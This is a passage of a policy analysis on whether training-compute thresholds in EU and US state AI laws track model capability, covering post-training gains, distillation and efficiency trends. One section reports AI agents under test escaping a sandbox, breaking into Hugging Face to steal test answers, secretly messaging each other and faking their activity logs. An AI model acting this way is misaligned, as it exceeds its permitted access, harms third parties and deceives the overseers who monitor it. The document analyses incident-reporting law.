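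They did the same for many other techniques of the time, using results that other researchers had published:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost each time the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
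| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | No change |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | No change |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | No change |

More pretraining improves nearly all of a model's abilities, while a technique may improve only one, so the gain of 3,900 in the last row doesn't make a model as good all round as one with 3,900 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure and more in the general picture. The models were also small and are now several generations old.

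Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fits a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's older models, and uses it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

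Roughly half of that gain came from the reasoning training and half from thinking longer on each question. These effects multiply, so a tenfold gain would combine a gain of about threefold from each. To separate them, the researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They assumed that 3.7 was 3.5 with reasoning training added. Kaplan's later figures support that assumption, since they put both models at a loss of 0.279.

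Post-training and run-time computing could greatly reduce the training compute at which a capability appears. Suppose a skill first appears in ordinary models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With a gain of 10, it would appear in reasoning models whose pretraining took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, and the extra training would add only a little to that. With a gain of 100, it would appear at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and with a gain of 1, it would still appear at 5 × 10^25.

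How much these methods help depends on the skill. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked. It found little on tests of creative writing and of identifying where a photograph was taken, but a great deal on mathematics, where a program can mark the answers. Gains in regulated capabilities probably vary in the same way. A hacking exercise has a clear result, because the model either gets into the system or doesn't. Checking advice on growing a pathogen may take a laboratory and several weeks, so that skill is much less suited to automatic training.

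### Do the returns level off?

Khatri and colleagues have done the largest public study of how ability grows with this kind of training, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, after reinforcement learning with compute C, as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how quickly the score climbs. If B is 2, about what the team fitted for its own method in one comparison, the model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

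The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, closely predicted the next 50,000 hours.

So returns level off for a given model, method and set of problems, but the ceiling can move. In one experiment, a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, longer reasoning and a larger model also raised it, while several popular refinements only brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), the training problems and the quality of the checker can also raise a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same roughly 53,000 mathematics problems, so part of the levelling off in their runs may be due to repetition. Anthropic, by contrast, trains its models on thousands of different reinforcement-learning environments, according to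 机器之心.

Ord is much more pessimistic. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate the climb from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Ord combines this with estimates that increasing run-time compute 1,000 times has about the same effect as increasing training compute 100 times. Together these figures imply that matching the hundredfold increase in pretraining between one GPT generation and the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

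On this account, reinforcement learning improved models for little extra compute only because it started so small. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025 and that other companies were not far behind.

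The argument rests on a few charts, mostly of results on one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from them. Progress also did not slow afterwards as Ord expected. By late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 179.4 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. That does not refute the narrower claim about reinforcement learning, because pretraining improved over the same period. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for the three Sonnets to 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

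### Better odds or new skills

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use those it has. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then compared how many test problems each model could solve in one attempt and in 1,024.

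Most often, the trained model did better than the original when given one attempt but worse when given 1,024. It had become more reliable at what it could already do, but its attempts were less varied. But on a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

The team also sorted the Qwen model's solutions by strategy. After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, but the original may have used those strategies too rarely for them to appear in so few attempts.

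A test that allows 1,024 attempts may therefore detect a skill at the end of pretraining, while a test that allows one may detect it only after reinforcement learning. The test with many attempts is appropriate for assessing what someone could do when trying to break into a copy of a program on their own machine, since they can fail a thousand times and keep going. Someone following instructions for a dangerous experiment usually can't fail that often, so the single-attempt test is more appropriate there.

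### Compute that goes into other models

Epoch AI's second issue is that a model's ability may come from compute spent on a different model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher." Ordinary training text gives the student only the token that came next, while the teacher can supply its probability for every possible next token. This extra information can let the student learn more per FLOP than it would from the text alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and, by Epoch AI's account, 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one called Behemoth.

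Consider a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion.

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Running the teacher over the student's text | 8 × 10^24 |
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 |

The student's own training used less than a fifth of the European threshold, but about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP went into making it possible. Rules differ on how much of this counts toward the student's total. The teacher's training may support dozens of students, so counting all of it toward each one would overstate the compute used to produce that student.

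Synthetic data works in a similar way, except that the student trains on text the other model has generated, not on its probabilities. Microsoft's phi-4 is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data, partly with the stronger GPT-4o, took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. Models now also generate whole practice environments, as they did for the Chinese model Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Techniques like these helped models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet match or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*.

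Reward models also use compute. When no program can mark an answer, developers train a separate model to grade it, and that model may have to process millions of attempts. OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a "universal verifier" of this kind. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the choice between a simple check of the final answer, which takes little compute but gives the model being trained little to learn from, and a reward model that grades each step, which gives it more to learn from but takes more compute.

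### After training ends

A finished model can improve without any change to its parameters, most simply by using more compute to reason before it answers. In OpenAI's chart for o1, accuracy rises from 20% to 80% as run-time compute increases a hundredfold, which Ord says is fairly typical of reasoning models on hard mathematics. By the conversion rate Ord uses, a 30-fold increase in run-time compute helps about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute.

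This uses very little compute next to training. If the 100-billion-parameter model from the first example makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, at 100,000 tokens each, it uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in total, one five-hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. That would be much too expensive for a company to offer to millions of customers, but it might not be for a single attacker with one important target.

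Models used to gain little from thinking for longer than they were trained to do. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving well past that point, and expects better handling of long contexts and teams of cooperating models to extend this further. A tester with a modest computing budget may therefore miss a capability that a user with a larger one would find.

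Tools and scaffolding also advance capabilities. Scaffolding is ordinary software that breaks up a task for a model, passes results from one step to the next and lets the model act on a computer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code turns a Claude model into a programming assistant that can read files and run programs. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's o3 did considerably better with tools than without. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, an agent built from several calls to the same model had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10 on a programming test, at about 80 times the running cost.

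People other than the developer can do all of this. Fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as pretraining, and scaffolding needs no training. Months after release, anyone who can download a model's parameters, or in many cases just pay to use the model, may bring out a capability that its developer never saw.

### Why totals may start to track ability again

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that all of these methods need a strong base model. The way reinforcement learning works supports this, since it has nothing to reward if every attempt fails. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that when models received the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with lower pretraining loss did better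 afterwards, and the relationship grew tighter as the amount increased. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster. These findings are compatible with Kaplan's figures, which compare models with very different amounts of later training.

Pretraining compute therefore still gives regulators some indication of which models could become dangerous with more work. Distillation makes it less reliable, because the strong base model can be the teacher rather than the model being assessed, and the teacher may belong to another company.

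The defenders' other reply is that reinforcement learning now takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four to five times a year. At that pace, reasoning training that starts at 10% of a given pretraining budget would match that budget within half a year. In *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Lambert thinks that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for most researchers, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

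If so, total training compute will rise along with ability. The 100-billion-parameter model in the first example used about 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, well under the European threshold. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning would raise that to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

But the total would still not reflect much of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's charts, scores rose by about the same amount each time reinforcement learning compute increased tenfold. If that holds generally, increasing it from 0.02% to 2% of pretraining compute improves scores as much as increasing it from 2% to 200%. The first increase adds about 2% to the model's total compute and the second roughly triples it, so only the second would make much difference to whether the model crosses a compute threshold.

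## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Both post-training and better pretraining methods can allow a much smaller training run to reach a given capability. Developers keep what they learn, so each year's models start from better methods than the previous year's. A gain in algorithmic efficiency is a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Effective compute is the number of FLOP that a fixed older method would need to match a newer model. If methods have become six times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

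### An estimate of sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made the best-known recent estimate. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on a single capability scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F like this:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

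Here k sets how much a model gains from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can match last year's capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

Measuring k required models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. Three families had enough data, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9, the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold a year.

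The estimate is very sensitive to k because k is in an exponent. With the same rise in b, a k of 0.20 would give a 4.4-fold fall a year, and a k of 0.12 would give about 12-fold. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from no fall to 50-fold a year. The high end comes from LLaMA 3.1, which has a central estimate of 20-fold a year. Ho and colleagues distrust that result but had no strong reason to drop it.

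An older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell 2.83-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, which is the usual source of the "threefold" figure. It measured how well models predict text. The newer study's sixfold figure comes from scoring finished models, so it includes gains from post-training, which may explain part of the difference.

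### Gains that appear only in large runs

The sixfold estimate assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check this. But the 2024 study tested whether the savings varied with scale in its historical data and found the effect negligible.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older kind of network called an LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenizers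 and similar changes included, the total stayed below 100, far less than the 22,000 that a 2024 study estimated for roughly the same period.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one that takes more compute to reach. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

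| Change | Compute saved at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two savings depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. All the savings together amount to 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, however, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in computer chips that Moore's law would give over the same period.

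A university laboratory has therefore gained much less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. Patel and Han (2026) provide some independent support in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with each year's public training recipe and each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But these figures cover only pretraining. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, so the gain from data may shrink with scale.

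*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large runs as conclusively shown, which seems too strong. The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending two fitted curves far beyond the data.

The rate also depends on what it is measured against. Every developer near a legal threshold already uses transformers, so a growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't reduce the compute that any of them needs. Gundlach and colleagues find that, for models that switch on only part of their parameters for each token, the efficiency advantage of successive models over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. A regulator wants to know how much less compute developers will need next year than this year, and a rate measured against the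 methods of 2012 can't be used to estimate that.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their methods with those of a few months earlier. If so, dependence on scale would inflate their figures only slightly. In his invented example, a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If the saving grows evenly between those points, it is still about a factor of 3 at 10^24. Dependence on scale would then make a new capability much harder to reach for a university laboratory, but only slightly harder for a company just below the European threshold.

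### What OpenAI's loss record can show

All these estimates rest on models released before 2026, and progress may since have sped up. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss offers some evidence. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. The record gives what researchers call log-perplexity:

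L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 means it typically gave that token a probability of about 40%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).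 Under the Chinchilla formula, loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate, so the acceleration needs an explanation.

A lower loss could come from more efficient methods, a bigger training run or both, and we can't tell which because OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and even two points on it would help. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes. If OpenAI disclosed the compute used to train both, the ratio would show roughly how much more efficient its pretraining had become.

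The forum contributor gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the sudden fall came from delayed progress arriving all at once. By METR's two slopes, loss fell by only about 0.05 a year on average from 2022 to late 2026. If gw is right, projecting the 2026 rate forward would be a mistake.

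The measurements have problems too. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The test sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Because the sample is all code, adding more code to the training data could lower the loss without making the model better at anything else. The loss for Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than for OpenAI's, so the curve is less likely to be purely an artefact.

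Loss doesn't capture the gains from post-training, so it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even as finished models began to improve faster. In 2026, according to Techkoll, loss fell sharply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes.

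The record is therefore a reason to doubt that the older rates still hold, but it doesn't supply a new one.

### How quickly a fixed line drifts

Suppose a capability needs C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, it needs

C = C₀/g^t

so the time until it needs only C is ln(C₀/C)/ln(g). The table applies this to a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws.

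| Annual fall | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023) | 37 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Threefold (close to the 2024 study) | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

By October 2026, the 10^26 figure had been in use for about three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year over that time, a capability that initially required 10^26 FLOP would end up requiring less than both the American and European thresholds. If it fell 2.1-fold a year, the capability would still require slightly more than the European threshold.

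A capability that first requires slightly more training compute than a threshold soon requires less. The imaginary company Alder used 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that can break into computers. A rival could match it with less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about two and a half months if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, or after about four months if it falls threefold.

These dates are only as reliable as the rates used to calculate them. At the highest rate in the range given by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in seven months, and at the lowest it would never fall that far. The rates also describe average performance on public benchmarks. The compute needed for a dangerous skill that depends on scarce text or laboratory feedback might fall much more slowly, while the compute needed for hacking, which programs can grade automatically,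 might fall faster.

Cheaper chips further reduce the cost of training a given capability, though not the FLOP it requires. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a capability that costs $70 million to train at 10^26 FLOP would cost about $4.6 million after 15 months. The cost would fall about fifteenfold, tenfold because training needs fewer operations and a further 1.5-fold because each operation costs less.

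### The largest developers get there first

The same gains also help whoever has the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer gets more from the compute it already has, so those with the most can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

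A leading developer might train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP while a smaller one has only 5 × 10^24 FLOP available. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the smaller developer would need about 31 months to match that model without using more compute. If its compute also grew fourfold a year, it would need about 17 months. By then the leader would have a more capable model. If the best algorithms work better in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the smaller developer would take longer.

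A high threshold would cover the leader's model, which is the first to have the capability. The smaller developer's model, trained on an unchanged budget, would fall below both the American and the European thresholds, though it could do the same things. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that capabilities will spread this way. They want the largest developers to test for new dangers and share their findings, and governments to prepare defences before the capabilities spread. That may be enough for a software flaw that engineers can repair within a year, but it helps much less with a biological weapon if no defence is available by the time the capability has spread.

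Their argument is about developers, but the laws count the compute used for each model. The developer with the most compute doesn't have to use it all on one run. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A new capability can therefore first appear in a model below the American threshold, even when its developer has more compute than most.

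### More models above the line

Training runs are growing while the compute needed for a given capability falls, so a fixed threshold also catches more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will have crossed each threshold by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 |
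| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 |

Public counts of models for 2026 are rough. If Crowell & Moring's "handful" of models above 10^26 FLOP means five, the number would have to triple each year for two years to reach even the bottom of the forecast range. Bertuzzi's figure for the European threshold, tens of models within months of April 2026, fits the forecast better. Both figures depend on outside estimates of training compute. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high, so the true number of models above 10^26 FLOP may be lower than the public count.

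Many of the models in the forecast will be far behind the frontier by 2028. Kumar and Manning also counted models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and their median forecast for that count stays at 14 to 16 a year. But the count only holds steady because the threshold rises as the largest runs grow. To keep covering models with a particular capability, the threshold would have to fall by the same factor that training efficiency improves.

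## Have compute thresholds missed models or caught the wrong ones?

If training keeps getting more efficient, a fixed compute threshold should miss a growing number of capable models. The laws are too new to provide much evidence yet, because California's SB 53 has applied only since January 2026 and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in 2027. But developers have disclosed enough about some models for outsiders to compare training compute with ability, and an incident in the summer of 2026 showed what California's law leaves out.

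### Claude models below the American threshold

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. None of the models below 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier model" under the three state laws, even if it was the most capable in the world when Anthropic released it.

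The forum contributor backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training. Post-training therefore does not make up the difference, which matters because the state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too.

Anthropic did not name the models, give a compute total for any of them or explain how it counts compute. It is unclear, for example, whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which Kaplan says still needs a great deal of it, as 机器之心 reports. In the earlier example of distillation, running the teacher took more than four times as much compute as training the student, so including that compute could move a model over the threshold.

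Updates can also push a model over the threshold, because California's law adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the same forum, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI often continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting again for each release. If three releases share one base model, the third could exceed 10^26 FLOP even though no single stage of its training came close.

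Nesov guesses that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were trained with more. A contributor to another forum discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, thought it plausible that Mythos was among the first models large enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. If these guesses are right, SB 53 covers Anthropic and its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, but many of the company's other models fall below the law's compute threshold.

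According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without slowing its own research or ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. The American threshold would then never cover that developer's models, even if they had the capabilities it is meant to catch.

### How an outside estimate can be four times too high

Nesov revised his estimate of the compute for the Opus 4 models after Anthropic's disclosure. The first two rows of this table are his guesses, and the other two follow from them by the rule C ≈ 6ND.

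| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The earlier guess was three times the American threshold, and the revised guess is below it. Both are well above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the revised guess is right, the state laws don't cover these models, but the European presumption still applies to them.

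The error is easy to make because nobody outside Anthropic knows how large its models are. Nesov estimated their size from the profit margin on running them, which meant assuming how fully the chips are used. He had assumed 60 to 70% but now thinks about 40% is more likely, which implies a smaller model for the same running cost. He guessed the number of training tokens separately, based on what would be compute-optimal for a model of this type.

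Estimates of training compute also depend on the number format. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained in an eight-bit format and now thinks it used sixteen bits. Chips usually perform twice as many operations per second with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit numbers, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. California's threshold counts an operation the same way in either format. So someone who knew how many chips a developer had used and for how long, but not the format, could be wrong about the FLOP total by a factor of two or more.

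backslashN fears that the disclosure undermines proposals for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer pretraining methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That is some comfort for anyone monitoring clusters, but much less for American regulators, because it puts the next model of that quality right at their threshold and any further gain in efficiency would take it below.

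### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. AI agents running on the models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

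SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported the remark and later asked the office about it. A spokesperson replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

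The "threshold" in the spokesperson's explanation concerns the kind of incident, not the amount of training compute. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, reached a conclusion similar to the state's in July, though they call it arguable. They explain that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial harm was limited.

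The fourth kind is deception. To qualify, a frontier model must deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the condition about testing, because OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. They are less sure about deception, because it was unclear from the public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties.

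The evidence on deception has become stronger since Snow testified. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident and reported in late August that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But the condition about catastrophic risk still has to be met, and the duty doesn't apply if any condition is unmet.

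The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. The deception category applies only to models above it, and OpenAI has not published the total training compute for either model. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so Wiener can be right only if OpenAI's models exceeded that threshold.

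A developer has to report an incident only if the model is above the compute threshold and the incident fits the definition. On the state's reading, the breach didn't fit the definition, so it would not have been reportable even if California had lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP or removed it. A broader definition would have made it reportable, but only if at least one of the models was above 10^26 FLOP.

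According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped mandatory audits, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

In August, OpenAI pointed to a different gap when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's own proposals followed in November in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its recommendations include wider incident reporting, according to the official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). This is consistent with the emergency office's earlier explanation.

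The breach is therefore good evidence that a law can miss a dangerous event for reasons unrelated to compute. Citing it as an example of a model falling below the 10^26 threshold would be wrong, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either model did.

### Two open models with nearly the same score

Two models from 2024 fall on opposite sides of the European threshold but scored almost the same on the MMLU exam. In DeepSeek's technical report, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 88.6%. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

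Meta used more than eleven times as much compute for Llama as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, with almost exactly the same exam result. Under the European rules, Llama would be presumed to pose a systemic risk and DeepSeek-V3 would not, although the Commission could still designate it. Any standard based on that exam would give the two models the same label, so the compute threshold has to be wrong about one of them. It misses DeepSeek-V3 if their ability was high enough to deserve scrutiny, and catches Llama too early if it was not.

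Neither result depends on a guess about a secret model. DeepSeek's total would have to be three times too low, or Meta's almost four times too high, for either model to fall on the other side of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 also stayed well below the threshold when its developer used reinforcement learning to turn it into the reasoning model R1-Zero. That training greatly improved the model's mathematics, but even the highest estimate of the compute it used adds only 20%, bringing the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

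Both models came out before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so this comparison concerns where the threshold falls, not how regulators have applied it. It also relies on MMLU, which tests general knowledge and reasoning, and two models with equal scores could differ a great deal in how much they would help someone plan a cyberattack or grow a pathogen.

### A larger run with a lower score

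Cases where a threshold triggered too early are harder to find, partly because companies seldom publicize expensive models that disappointed them. The nearest case is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at roughly ten times that, which would be 2 × 10^26, twice the American threshold.

GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142.5, although it probably needed less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, which used well below 10^26 FLOP by outside estimates. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their publicly available configurations and its own in the best internal ones. That makes comparisons between the companies somewhat unfair but doesn't affect a comparison between two OpenAI models.

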